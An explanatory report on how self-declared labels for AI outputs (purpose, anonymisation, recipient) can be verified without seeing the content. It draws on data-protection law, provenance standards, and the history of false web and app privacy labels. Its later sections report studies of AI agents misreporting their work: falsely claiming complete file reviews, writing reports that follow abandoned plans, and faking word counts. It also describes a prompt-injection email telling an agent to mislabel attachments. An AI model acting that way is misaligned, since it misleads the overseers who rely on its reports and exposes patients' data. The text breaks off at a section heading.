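# Self-declared purpose, anonymisation and recipient of AI outputs, and how to verify them without reading the content

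## What is a declaration about an AI output?

A declaration about an AI output is a short statement, attached as metadata, of what the output is for, how far it is anonymised, and who receives it. Either the AI system or the organisation that runs it can write the declaration. Declarations become important when outputs leave an organisation faster than anyone can read them, or when the person who should check them has no right to read them, because the checker must then rely on the declaration instead of the content.

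A hospital might run an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. Each month the agent sends 10,000 outputs to outside parties: letters to family doctors, claims to insurers, figures to disease registries and data sets to researchers. One output, a table of cases of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), carries the declaration "research, k = 10, University X". This states the purpose (research), the degree of anonymisation (a k-anonymity value of 10) and the recipient (University X). A table reaches k = 10 when every row shares its identifying attributes, such as age band, sex and postcode, with at least nine other rows. Someone who knows those facts about a neighbour then can't use them to narrow the search to fewer than ten rows.

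The rows and figures of the table are the payload. The hospital is the operator: it runs the AI system and answers for what the system sends out. The reviewer is whoever has to check declarations without access to the payload, perhaps an auditor, a regulator or the hospital's own ethics board. A reviewer who could open the file would need a minute to compute k. (Purpose would stay difficult even then, since nothing in a table of sepsis cases settles what a university will do with it.)

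### Why the reviewer may not read

In the hospital, the obstacle is medical secrecy. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), professional secrecy can override the duty to inform people about data obtained from someone else. A manufacturer whose agent sends specifications to suppliers will cite trade secrets, and the legal publisher Mondaq describes a European proposal that would let data holders withhold these under certain conditions. Zero data retention is a contract term under which an AI provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing them. OpenAI by default stores logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but it excludes the content of customers it has approved for such terms, with exceptions such as images that a classifier flags as possible child abuse. A reviewer without clearance may commit an offence just by reading state secrets.

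Some of these obstacles are easier to overcome than others. The hospital's doctors can look at the sepsis table whenever they need to, and a court might order the hospital to produce it. If the provider never stored a response, no one can read it unless the customer kept a copy.

### What data-protection law already requires

Two of the three items, purpose and recipient, already appear in privacy notices. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation that processes personal data to tell the people concerned its purposes, the legal basis, and the recipients or categories of recipients. If it collects the data from the person, it must do this at the time of collection. If it gets the data elsewhere, it must do this within a month, and no later than the first disclosure if it plans to pass the data on. If it later wants to use the data for another purpose, it must tell them that purpose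 before it starts. Article 12 also provides for standardised icons, machine-readable in electronic form, which are close to a label that travels with the data.

Article 30 of the European Union's regulation adds an internal record, which the organisation must show to the supervisory authority on request.

| | Notice to the person (Articles 13 and 14) | Record for the authority (Article 30) | Declaration on the sepsis table |
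|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | purposes and legal basis | purposes | research |
| Anonymisation | no entry | "where possible", a general description of security measures | k = 10 |
| Recipient | recipients or categories of recipients | categories of recipients | University X |
| Unit | personal data obtained about someone | a processing activity | one output |

Anonymisation is the weak row, because a general description of security measures is much less specific than a figure such as k. The reason is that the regulation covers only information about an identified or identifiable person, so its other duties don't apply to a table in which nobody is identifiable. Whether a table counts as anonymous may also depend on who holds it. Mondaq's *EU Omnibus* explains that the European Commission wants to judge identifiability separately for each organisation, so the same data set could be personal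 only for recipients with the means to re-identify people. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that the member states would rather keep the existing definition.

A record entry also covers a different unit, the processing activity. According to Thomas Helbing's *Records of Processing Activities (Article 30 GDPR)*, a guide on a lawyer's website, a single activity may bundle many operations, such as everything a marketing tool makes possible. The hospital could probably cover all its research exports with one entry, and an authority reading it would not learn that the sepsis table existed. The entry must still be correct, since the record "must reflect the reality" of the processing, according to *Record of processing activities*, guidance from CNIL, the French data protection authority.

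Organisations with fewer than 250 staff need not keep the record, though this exemption has never covered health data. The threshold may soon rise. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD : le registre allégé pour les entreprises de moins de 1 000 salariés* (2026) reported in November that the European Parliament had voted to raise it to 1,000 employees, with exceptions. In *A view from Brussels*, Roccia points out that the exceptions include high-risk processing and public authorities, and she expects the change to alter very little. A hospital that handles patient records in bulk would most likely still have to keep the record.

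### Labels for AI outputs

We found no standard or proposal that asks for the purpose, anonymisation and recipient of each output, though one may exist. Several come close. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark certain AI-generated content, and the law firm Hunton's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* says this requirement will apply from 2 December 2026 to systems that were on the market before August. The mark covers the content's origin but not its recipient.

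*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) suggests labels for text written with AI help, which can apply to a single paragraph. The core labels cover form, generation and evaluation, and an extended set adds intent, control and traceability. Intent seems closest to purpose, but the scheme has no label for recipient or anonymisation. The paper also cites a March 2026 rule from CNPq, the Brazilian research council, that requires researchers to declare which AI tool they used and for what purpose. This covers the purpose of using the tool in the research, not the purpose of the resulting text.

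Other work starts with the system that produces the output. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) drew on about 80 sources in *AI Identity* to examine how to identify AI agents and hold them accountable. They found no single standard that covers an agent's life from enrolment to oversight. They describe the model card, in which a developer states a model's training data and intended use, as a disclosure that nobody can verify cryptographically.

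The most general container is Content Credentials, an open standard published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) for recording the history of images, video, audio and documents. A Content Credential holds "assertions", which are statements somebody makes about the file. C2PA makes some of them compulsory, such as whether the file is new or someone opened an existing one for editing. Anyone can also define their own assertions. The hospital could therefore already write "research", "k = 10" and "University X" into a Content Credential, but the standard includes no test of whether they are true.

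### Present, authentic, true

A declaration is present if the output carries one. It is authentic if the named issuer issued it and nobody has altered it since. It is true if it correctly describes the payload, the recipient and the use. A declaration can easily have some of these properties but not others. For example, if the smallest group of matching rows in the sepsis table contains three patients, a declaration of k = 10 with the hospital's valid signature is present and authentic but false.

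Authenticity rests on well-understood cryptography, mainly the hash. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256, the example C2PA names. Changing one digit in the table produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. A record that contains the hash can therefore be matched to that exact file.

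A commitment uses such a string to fix the payload in advance. On the day it sends the table, the hospital computes

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where $m$ is the payload, $r$ a long random number, $\|$ joins the two end to end and $H$ is the hash function. It gives $c$ to the reviewer, who can learn nothing about the patients from it. If a court later orders disclosure, the hospital hands over $m$ and $r$, the reviewer repeats the computation, and the result will differ from $c$ if anyone has changed the table in the meantime. The random number protects short payloads. Without it, a reviewer who knew that an output consisted of the word "positive" or the word "negative" could hash both and see which one matched. All this presupposes that somebody keeps $m$ and $r$. Once the payload is gone, nobody can open the commitment.

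A digital signature ties a statement to its issuer. The hospital keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, normally with a certificate from a recognised body confirming that the key belongs to the hospital. The hospital's software computes the signature, a code, from the private key and the text of the declaration, and anyone can test it with the public key. The test fails if a single character of the declaration has changed or if somebody used a different private key. The hospital should sign the declaration and $c$ together, because otherwise someone could copy a genuine "k = 10" from a harmless table and attach it to a dangerous one.

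Content Credentials combine these parts: software hashes the content, records the hash among the assertions and signs the whole. C2PA is candid about what a successful check means. The check covers whether the provenance information is well-formed and free of tampering and whether the signer belongs to a known trust list, and it involves no judgement on whether the information is "true". A white paper from C2PA (2025) carries the same disclaimer. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, which proposes a format for records of AI answers, draw the same line: a record can be complete, signed and independently verifiable while the answer it describes is wrong. (Both work for the organisation that develops the system they describe, but the point doesn't depend on their results.)

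A signed "k = 10" is as reliable as the hospital that signed it, which may be very reliable. The signature also keeps the hospital from plausibly denying that it made the statement, which matters once there are penalties for false statements.

A reviewer without the payload can verify somewhat less than C2PA's ordinary users, who hold the file and can recompute its hash. A similar case arises within C2PA when someone composes a picture from other pictures. The credential can include each ingredient's credentials but usually not its data, and without the data nobody can check the hash again. The software therefore validates each ingredient when adding it and records the result. The hospital's reviewer is always in the position of someone reading that record. They can check the signature, but they have to trust someone else that $c$ belongs to the file that went to University X.

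A declaration's presence has weaker protection than its authenticity. Adding Content Credentials is voluntary and anyone can strip them out, although invisible watermarks and fingerprint look-ups can sometimes lead back to a stored copy. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials. The World Privacy Forum notes in its report on the standard that missing metadata can count against content. In the hospital, a missing declaration could mean a software fault, an output that needed no declaration, or a leak.

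### How declarations fail

The declarer may lie. For example, someone at the hospital may know that the smallest group has three patients but write k = 10 because the university's ethics committee requires that value.

A declaration may be wrong without the declarer knowing. Suppose the hospital's software counted groups by age, sex and postcode, and nobody realised that the admission date in column seven also singles patients out. A correct declaration can also become wrong later, for example if University X passes the table on to a commercial sponsor. Signatures can spread this kind of error. According to C2PA, if someone crops a photograph with a tool that doesn't record the change, the next person to sign the file implicitly attests to the crop as well, whether or not they noticed it. Ozturk and Aydiner's format partly addresses the problem by requiring a system to record an unavailable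 measurement as unavailable, with a reason, and forbidding it to fill the gap with zero or a default score. A reviewer can then see that k was not computed and act on that.

A declarer can also omit outputs. Suppose the hospital correctly declares 9,900 of its 10,000 monthly outputs but does not declare the other 100. Every declaration the reviewer receives is authentic and true, so checking them one at a time cannot reveal the missing 100.

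The distinction matters because the remedies hardly overlap. A fine may deter a liar, but it cannot make a hospital notice the admission dates, though it may get someone to look for them. A better method of computing k helps people who don't know their declaration is wrong, but it does not stop anyone from lying. To detect omissions, the reviewer needs an independent count of the outputs that left the organisation.

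### Who writes the declaration

Either the model or the operator can produce a declaration such as "Research, k = 10, University X". The model may generate it along with the table, as part of its output. Or the operator may assemble it from sources outside the model, taking the recipient from the mail server's log, k from a script that counts rows, and the purpose from the project file in the research office.

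A declaration from the model is subject to the model's weaknesses. The model may have no access to the address where the mail system finally delivers the table, and it can write "k = 10" without having counted anything. Outsiders may also influence it through prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that a model processes. Otsuka and colleagues point out that such an attack can manipulate the instructions that define an agent's role. For example, an e-mail in the agent's inbox could contain an instruction to label every attachment as anonymised. Authenticating the machine does not help, because a credential for the running process authenticates "the container and not the content", in the words of the same survey, and does not guarantee what the process will do next.

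An operator's declaration avoids much of this, but the operator has the most to gain from a favourable label. The operator is also responsible in either case. An AI agent has no legal personality, the GDPR places its duties on the organisation that controls the processing, and OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for their users' compliance with its policies.

This produces an awkward and probably common mixed case, in which the model generates "k = 10" with no basis and the hospital's software signs it automatically. For the hospital this is a failure of knowledge, whatever one calls it in the model, and the reviewer can't tell from the signature that nobody at the hospital looked at the number. It would help if the declaration recorded whether a model, a program or a person supplied each entry. "University X" looks the same on the label whether it was copied from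 a mail log or generated by a language model, but the reviewer has good reason to trust the copied entry more.

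## How truthful were earlier self-declared labels?

The closest predecessor of the hospital's declaration is the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a web standard from 2002. W3C (2002), the consortium that issues web standards, presented it as the joint work of privacy advocates, data protection commissioners and internet companies. A website using P3P described its handling of personal data in a fixed vocabulary that covered purpose, recipient and identifiability. The visitor's browser compared that description with the visitor's preferences, so nobody had to read the privacy policy. Researchers later examined tens of thousands of P3P labels, and then similar labels on apps in Apple's App Store, and found that a large share were false, meaningless or at odds with other documents.

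### The vocabulary of P3P

A site could publish a full policy as a structured file, and a compact policy as a string of short tokens that its server sent with a cookie. A cookie is a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser, often to recognise a returning visitor. Three of the vocabulary's elements correspond to the items in the hospital's declaration. The definitions here follow the plain-language versions reproduced in *Token Attempt*, a Carnegie Mellon University study (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010).

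| Element | What the site declares | Examples of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PURPOSE | why it uses the data | CUR: to provide the service the visitor requested. TEL: to market to the visitor by telephone. PSA: for research that may link data to an ID code but not to a person's identity |
| RECIPIENT | who may receive the data | OUR: companies that help fulfil the request and may not use the data for anything else. UNR: companies whose privacy policies the site doesn't know. PUB: people who can see it in a public area |
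| NON-IDENTIFIABLE | that it keeps nothing that could identify the visitor personally | NID |

A letter after most purpose and recipient tokens showed whether a practice applied always (a), only to visitors who opted in (i), or to everyone who had not opted out (o). NID had no degrees, so it was much less precise than "k = 10".

Sites declared only the practices they followed, so leaving out a token amounted to denying that practice. For example, a site that omitted every category of data was in effect declaring that it collected none. The standard forbade false or misleading statements, but Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues (2006) acknowledge in *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* that it had no technical mechanism to make sites follow their policies, and left enforcement to laws and self-regulation.

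### What Internet Explorer checked

Microsoft built P3P into Internet Explorer, and versions 6 to 8 used compact policies to decide which cookies to accept. Under the default setting, which most people kept, the browser rejected any third-party cookie (one from a company other than the site being visited, such as an advertising network) without a compact policy. If there was a policy, the browser searched it for combinations of tokens which meant that the company collected identifying data and gave the visitor no choice about it. If it found such a combination, it rejected third-party cookies and kept first-party ones only for the current session. It accepted all other cookies.

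The browser did not check whether the tokens existed, whether required ones were missing, or whether they contradicted each other. A nonsense string passed because it contained no forbidden combination. An advertiser would lose its cookies if it admitted profiling visitors without their consent or declared nothing, but would keep them if it sent gibberish. In 2009 Facebook's entire compact policy was "HONK", which is not a P3P token. Amazon's was "AMZN".

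### Errors in a third of the policies

In August 2010, Leon and colleagues crawled 55,636 web addresses and obtained compact policies from 33,139 of them. They looked for errors visible in the policy string itself, and 11,176 policies, or 34%, contained at least one. To judge whether a policy was true, they would have needed to know what the site did with its data.

The most common error was a missing token, such as one for purpose or recipient, which affected 6,402 policies. Another 3,839 contained tokens that don't exist in the standard, and some policies had both faults. The rest of the errors were contradictions. Almost 4,000 sites declared that they analysed individuals but listed no data that could identify one, and 366 declared NID, which means they keep nothing identifiable, together with a token that implies identifying data. NID appeared in about 6% of all policies, so roughly a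 fifth of the sites that declared it contradicted themselves.

Internet Explorer would have accepted the cookies sent with 98% of the faulty policies and with nearly all the correct ones, so its filter blocked very few labelled cookies.

The crawl found no evidence that sites with an outside seal had more accurate compact policies. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, had given its seal to 391 of the sites with compact policies, and 34% of those sites also had errors in their policies.

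Checks of this kind miss any false statement that is well formed. A writer on the O'Reilly technology blog had recommended a compact policy of eleven tokens that would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting". It contained none of the errors in the Carnegie Mellon tests, and the crawler found it 4,360 times. Leon and colleagues then compared it by hand with the ordinary privacy policies of 30 sites that used it. Half the sites had no privacy policy they could find. Ten had one that mentioned cookies, and none of the ten matched the string. (In most cases the policy was silent on practices that the string declared, so it failed to support the label without refuting it.)

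The string used by Hulu, the video service, shows the same weakness. It failed the automated test because of a typing error, OPT for OTP. The string also included NID, a claim of anonymity, but the researchers learned from Hulu's privacy policy that the company might link cookies to identifiable people. Without the typing error, the false claim would have passed the test.

The researchers checked 41 sites by hand and found major discrepancies at 15 and slight ones at four; the other 22 had nothing to compare. The sample is too small to give an error rate, and the researchers had picked sites that already looked suspicious. But Leon and colleagues also recount that in 2008 Cranor, Egelman and three co-authors compared full P3P policies with ordinary privacy policies at 21 popular websites and found conflicts at every site, mostly over purposes, recipients and categories of data.

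### Labels written for the gatekeeper

The second famous string in the sample, "CAO PSA OUR", appeared 2,756 times and came from Microsoft's support pages. Internet Explorer treated a page inside a frame as third-party content even if it came from the same server as the page around it. This made ordinary websites lose track of their users' sessions, and Microsoft recommended the string as a workaround. The string is invalid because it lacks two required elements.

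Someone who pasted in the string to repair a broken login page was unlikely to be trying to deceive visitors about research on their data. They probably thought of the string as a setting that made the cookie work, not as a statement. When a label grants access and nobody checks it, people write whatever grants access and eventually stop asking what it means.

Other errors look like honest misunderstanding, though the study's best evidence for the difference is indirect. P3P required every site with a compact policy to have a full policy too, which took work to write. About 27% of sites with a clean compact policy had a full policy, compared with 7% of those with invalid or missing tokens and 35% of those with a contradictory NID. The operators in this last group seem to have made an effort but misunderstood the definition. The most common contradiction was between NID and the token for e-mail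 addresses, which suggests that many webmasters didn't realise an e-mail address identifies a person.

Leon and colleagues thought the detectable errors would decline if Internet Explorer started rejecting faulty strings, because companies would then have a reason to correct them, but that other errors, harder to detect automatically, might become more common. The second possibility matters more for a reviewer, because a webmaster whose "CAO PSA OUR" is rejected can copy the O'Reilly string, which the browser accepts, without making the label any truer. American regulators had the power to act against deceptive machine-readable policies but had not used it by 2010. Neither prediction was tested. Work on P3P 1.1 stopped in 2006 for lack of support from software makers, and W3C formally retired the document in 2018.

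### Apple's privacy labels

Apple introduced its own labels in December 2020. A developer must declare which data an app collects and whether that data is linked to the user. For most data, the developer must also choose from six purposes, such as analytics or advertising. The labels have no field for the recipient's name. Developers who collect nothing can choose "Data Not Collected" without giving further details.

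Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, compared such labels with the data apps sent. They took 1,687 popular apps from the German App Store and filled an iPhone with "honey data", made-up values, such as a device name, that they could recognise later. They ran each app for one minute without touching the screen, decrypted the phone's traffic by routing it through their own computer, and searched it for the planted values.

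At least 276 apps, more than a quarter of those with labels, sent data that their labels didn't mention. Another 641 apps had no label yet. Many of the violations were minor. The planted item that turned up most often was the operating system version, which 153 apps sent without declaring it and which the researchers hesitate to call personal data. More seriously, 70 apps sent Apple's advertising identifier without declaring any tracking, although the phone had replaced the identifier with zeros because the user had not agreed to tracking.

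The figure of 276 could be too low or too high. The test would miss any data that an app sends after the first minute, once someone logs in, or in scrambled form. But Apple counts data as "collected" only if the company stores it for longer than it needs to answer the request, so an app that sends a location which is then deleted immediately has not broken its label, and nobody can see from the phone what happens on the server. The method also doesn't identify what the data is used for, although a later tool, Lalaine, tries to infer purposes from data flows.

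In *Honesty is the Best Policy*, Ali, Balash and colleagues (2024) trained language models to extract data practices from privacy policies, then compared the results with the labels of 474,669 apps. Of the apps labelled "Data Not Collected", 97% had a privacy policy that indicated otherwise.

That figure is weaker evidence than the 276, because both documents come from the developer and either may be false when they disagree. Lawyers tend to write policies broadly, and many developers copy a template that mentions every practice they might adopt. Ali and colleagues name templates and confusion over Apple's definitions among the likely causes. A flashlight app with a policy copied from a shop's would count among the 97% even if it never sent any data. The comparison is good at finding labels that need a closer look, and Ali and colleagues suggest using it as a first check that warns developers.

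### Error or deceit?

In *Because I didn’t touch these and even don’t know why I should* (2026), Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues asked developers why labels are false, which neither the traffic test nor the comparison of documents reveals. They first tracked the labels of 926,240 apps from 2021 to October 2024 and found that only 51,364, under 6%, had ever changed. They then e-mailed 7,000 developers, received 128 answers and interviewed 19 people.

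Few of the developers interviewed admitted to mislabelling their apps on purpose, but many were confused. Several didn't know what data the advertising or analytics code in their apps collected, because another company had written the code and received the data. This fits the traffic test, where the undeclared data mostly went to such companies. In larger firms the legal department filled in the label, and the programmers never looked at it. One developer said that once Apple had approved a label, "we just assume it's good to go". Koch and colleagues found no sign that Apple was checking the labels, so developers may have been relying on a check that never happened.

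Alsahdi and colleagues conclude that inaccurate labels come mostly from uncertainty and poor organisation, and less from intent. This is probably true of the people they spoke to, who were mainly hobbyists and solo developers. But fewer than 2% of the developers they contacted replied, and those who had lied had little reason to reply.

While 14,056 apps dropped "Data Not Collected", only 1,604 adopted it. If the original errors had been random, about as many developers should have found that they had declared too much as too little. The imbalance doesn't prove that the errors were lopsided, because some apps had added advertising in the meantime. Even lopsided errors can be honest when the most flattering answer is also the quickest to fill in. But developers also had reasons to choose that answer whether or not it was true: some used the label to market their apps as privacy-friendly, and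 one reported that Apple approves apps faster if they collect no data.

Changing a label did not reliably improve it. After changes, 11,596 labels matched the apps' privacy policies more closely on broad types of data use, and 9,942 matched them less closely. For the detailed categories of data, more labels got worse than got better. Many policies are loosely written, so this is weak evidence about whether the labels were true, but it suggests that few developers were systematically correcting them. The number of changes rose in 2023, around the time Apple announced "privacy manifests", files that describe what third-party code collects, so developers may well have needed this information more than they needed warnings.

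### Assurances about AI watermarks

AI companies now make comparable declarations about their own outputs. The marking duty in the EU's AI Act took effect for new systems in August 2026, and Anthropic disclosed that the text of every Claude model released from then on would carry a watermark that users can't turn off. The method builds on Google's SynthID-Text. When the model has several suitable next words, the system uses a secret key to slightly favour some of them, and a detector with the same key can later count how often those words appear. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) collects the company's assurances and examines what it would take to establish whether each is true.

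| Assurance | What would settle it for the deployed system | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Readers can't perceive the watermark | blind comparison of outputs with and without it | outsiders, if the vendor supplies both versions |
| It has no practical effect on quality | the same outputs and an agreed quality test | outsiders, if the vendor supplies both versions |
| It adds no hidden characters or extra tokens | inspecting the text and the token count | anyone |
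| It carries no identifying information and can't be traced to a person or organisation | an audit of how the company assigns its keys | an independent auditor, and no accredited body exists yet |
| It survives light editing but not a full rewrite | editing tests against the company's own detector | outsiders, if the vendor gives access to the detector |

The assurance that anyone can test has held up so far. The one about identifying information is the most instructive here, because it is a declaration about anonymity. If Anthropic used a separate key for each customer, it could find out who had generated a text by trying the keys until one matched, without having added anything to the text. An outsider couldn't tell this apart from a system with one key for everybody. Nobody has shown that Anthropic does this, and the published SynthID-Text method embeds no information about the user. But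 neither a sceptic nor Anthropic can settle the question, even though both can read all of the output. A reviewer checking this declaration would need access to the key store rather than the payload.

Nemecek and colleagues also tested the published method on two open models. On prose, the watermark had no more effect than rerunning the model with a different random seed. On programming tasks, it lowered one model's correctness by about three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's. These results support the assurance about quality, but they come from the public software in its default configuration, and outsiders can't tell which configuration or strength Anthropic uses. Similarly, if the hospital published the script that computes k, the reviewer could confirm that the script counts correctly but not that the hospital had run it on the sepsis table.

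### From web labels to AI outputs

Labels on AI outputs create almost the same incentive. If the hospital's mail gateway releases every data set labelled "k = 10" and holds back the others, whoever configures the agent will soon learn this and can put that label in the template for all outputs, perhaps just to clear a backlog.

Consistency checks also work for AI outputs, since they don't require reading the content. A reviewer could reject "k = 10" on an output declared as a referral letter to a patient's family doctor, because such a letter has to name the patient. That would catch careless declarations with little effort, but it would do little about "research, k = 10, University X", which is consistent whether or not it is true.

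The traffic test does not work for the sepsis table. Koch and colleagues could install any app, feed it invented data and read everything it sent. There is only one sepsis table, it contains real patients' data, and the reviewer cannot read it. The hospital could let the reviewer add a fictitious patient to its records, but somebody would still have to search the outgoing tables for that patient.

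The error rates don't transfer to computed labels either. People wrote P3P strings and app labels by hand and often left them unchanged for years, whereas software can compute k for each new table. This removes outdated labels and much of the misunderstanding, but a script that omits admission dates from the calculation will mislabel every table that contains them.

Unlike the hospital's declarations, P3P labels were public. Leon and colleagues discovered the copied strings only because they could compare thousands of policies. A reviewer who receives all of the hospital's declarations could look for the same pattern. Real tables differ, so the sizes of their smallest groups should vary, for example 11, 14 or 23. If every declaration gave ten, the reviewer would have reason to ask how the hospital arrived at that number. There could be an innocent explanation, such as software that coarsens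 each table only until its smallest group reaches ten.

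## Do AI models report truthfully on their own outputs?

AI models often misreport their own work. In tests from 2026, agents regularly claimed to have finished jobs that their logs showed to be unfinished. An agent that labels its own output should be better informed than the people who filled in P3P strings and app labels, many of whom didn't know what their software did with the data, because the model that writes "k = 10" has usually just produced the table. Training can make a model report more of its failures, but only those it has detected. Software can also catch some false claims by comparing them with records that the model can't alter. None of the researchers asked a model to declare a purpose, a degree of anonymisation or a recipient, so their findings apply to the hospital only by analogy.

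### Lies, guesses and mistakes

In the Anthropic study *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) count a statement as a lie if the model that generated it believes it to be false, whether or not the model intends to deceive. They can't look up a model's belief, so they infer it from what the model answers when nothing pushes it to lie. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, answered a set of multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt was neutral, which is evidence that it had the knowledge, but wrongly when the prompt implied that the user meant harm.

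By this definition, a false "k = 10" from the hospital's agent is a lie only if the agent counted and got a smaller number. If it never counted, the number is a guess, and if its count left out the admission dates, the number is a mistake. Training in honesty doesn't prevent the mistake, but it could help with the guess, since an honest model would at least report that it had not counted.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy, using prompts that pressure a model to say something false. One of its metrics repeats the same prompt ten times, and every model scored considerably lower on it than on a single run. Those models are old by now, but the result still suggests that testing an agent on a handful of declarations is not enough to show it will be honest across 10,000 a month.

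### Claims of finished work

An agent's log records its actions, so we can use it to check whether the agent counted the rows. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested twelve models this way, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They gave each agent a folder of files to review, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked it to state how it had scoped the review. Everything fitted into the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so no agent had to skip a file for lack of room. The researchers leniently counted a file as touched if a single line unique to it had reached the model.

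| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80.4% misled the reader, either by falsely claiming full coverage or by not mentioning the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. A reader who trusted every report that did not admit a gap would have been right about the coverage in only 37% of cases.

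The researchers also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. More capable models were no more candid about incomplete reviews than weaker ones from the same company. When the researchers required agents to delegate parts of the work to subagents, coverage improved, but agents still concealed the gap in at least 83% of the reviews that remained incomplete.

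These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary jobs. Smyth and colleagues tested only five scenarios, and they chose large folders with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Labelling one sepsis table is a smaller job, but checking forty columns for anything that singles out a patient is still long and tedious, and the answer is very short. An agent could easily report that it had checked every column when it had not.

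The developers know about the problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic measures "false completion claims" in its system cards (the reports it publishes with its models) for the Claude 5 generation, and concedes in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6. In the hospital, one agent might compute k and another write the declaration. The second agent would then put any false claim by the first on the label without having looked at the table.

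Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of a finished job, because graders often see only the final report. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that, still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The remedy may still have helped, since the rate might have been higher without it and the tasks in the benchmark were all possible. But the result suggests that honesty about impossible tasks carries over poorly to tasks that are possible but tedious.

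### Short summaries and abandoned plans

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. They split each agent's final message into claims and matched these to the log of tool calls, the steps in which an agent uses other software to do things such as read a file or run a command. The claims referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the final message and asked to list the kinds of action behind it recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

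Some of this is just brevity, since few developers want a summary that lists every command. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all twelve files" counts as reporting only one.

Agents often state a plan before they act, and the same study found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. If the hospital's agent planned to e-mail the table to a named professor at University X, but the message bounced and the agent sent it to a departmental mailbox instead, a declaration that followed the plan would still name the professor.

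Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also wanted to count false claims, so they had a language model judge whether the log supported the claims that simple rules couldn't classify. When they checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they found that the log did not support 63 of the claims, and that the model had accepted 37 of those 63. They therefore drew no conclusion about how often agents' reports are false. An operator who has one model check another's declarations should expect it to accept unsupported claims too, until a test shows otherwise.

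Both studies relied on the agents' full logs. In the hospital those logs are full of patient data so, like the table, they are off limits to the reviewer. The reviewer must therefore rely on someone inside the hospital, or on the model's own account of where it fell short.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to obtain such an account. The model first answers the user as usual. It then receives a system message, which is an instruction from the operator's side, to report on that answer. In the report, the model first lists every instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have met, including implicit ones. It then assesses whether the answer met each of them, and finally lists uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

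During training, a separate reward model scores the report on how complete the list is, how accurate the assessment is and how well it covers the uncertainties. (A reward is a score that training pushes the model to increase.) This score and the reward for the main answer do not affect each other, so a model that cheated in its answer loses nothing by admitting it and gets a better score for the report.

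One of OpenAI's examples resembles an unfounded claim of "k = 10". A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model wrote that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, so someone who read only the letter would have thought the model had counted the words. In its confession, the model reported that the letter did not meet the word counts.

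The hospital could ask for a confession with every declaration. The third part might be the most useful, because a reviewer who can't see the table could learn of a possible problem from an entry such as "I did not test whether admission dates identify patients". But OpenAI found that when the model failed to confess, it was almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised its mistake. An agent that doesn't treat admission dates as identifying would therefore not report them as a problem.

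### What the 4.4% measures

OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to make it break instructions, cheat or invent facts. On average across these tests, the model broke a rule and did not confess in 4.4% of cases, which OpenAI calls "false negatives".

This is easy to misread as the share of violations that the model left unconfessed. It is a share of all cases, including those in which the model broke no rule. To get the share of violations, one has to divide by the rate of violations $v$:

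$$P(\text{no confession} \mid \text{violation}) = \frac{0.044}{v}$$

A rate of 4.4% means 44 unconfessed violations in 1,000 outputs. How bad that is depends on how many violations there were in total. The rates in this table are assumptions for illustration, not results from OpenAI.

| Assumed rate of violations | Violations in 1,000 outputs | Unconfessed | Share of violations left unconfessed |
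|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 44 | 8.8% |
| 20% | 200 | 44 | 22% |
| 10% | 100 | 44 | 44% |

The last column matters most to the hospital because violations should be rarer in ordinary work than in tests that provoke them. If 100 of the hospital's 10,000 monthly declarations were false, a model that left 8.8% of violations unconfessed would fail to confess about nine of them, and one that left 44% unconfessed would fail to confess 44.

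If the better of these two models also wrongly confessed to a fault in 2% of the 9,900 correct declarations (again an assumption), it would raise 198 false alarms alongside 91 real ones. The reviewer could not tell the false alarms from the real ones without the payload, so hospital staff would have to do it.

### Why the confessions improved

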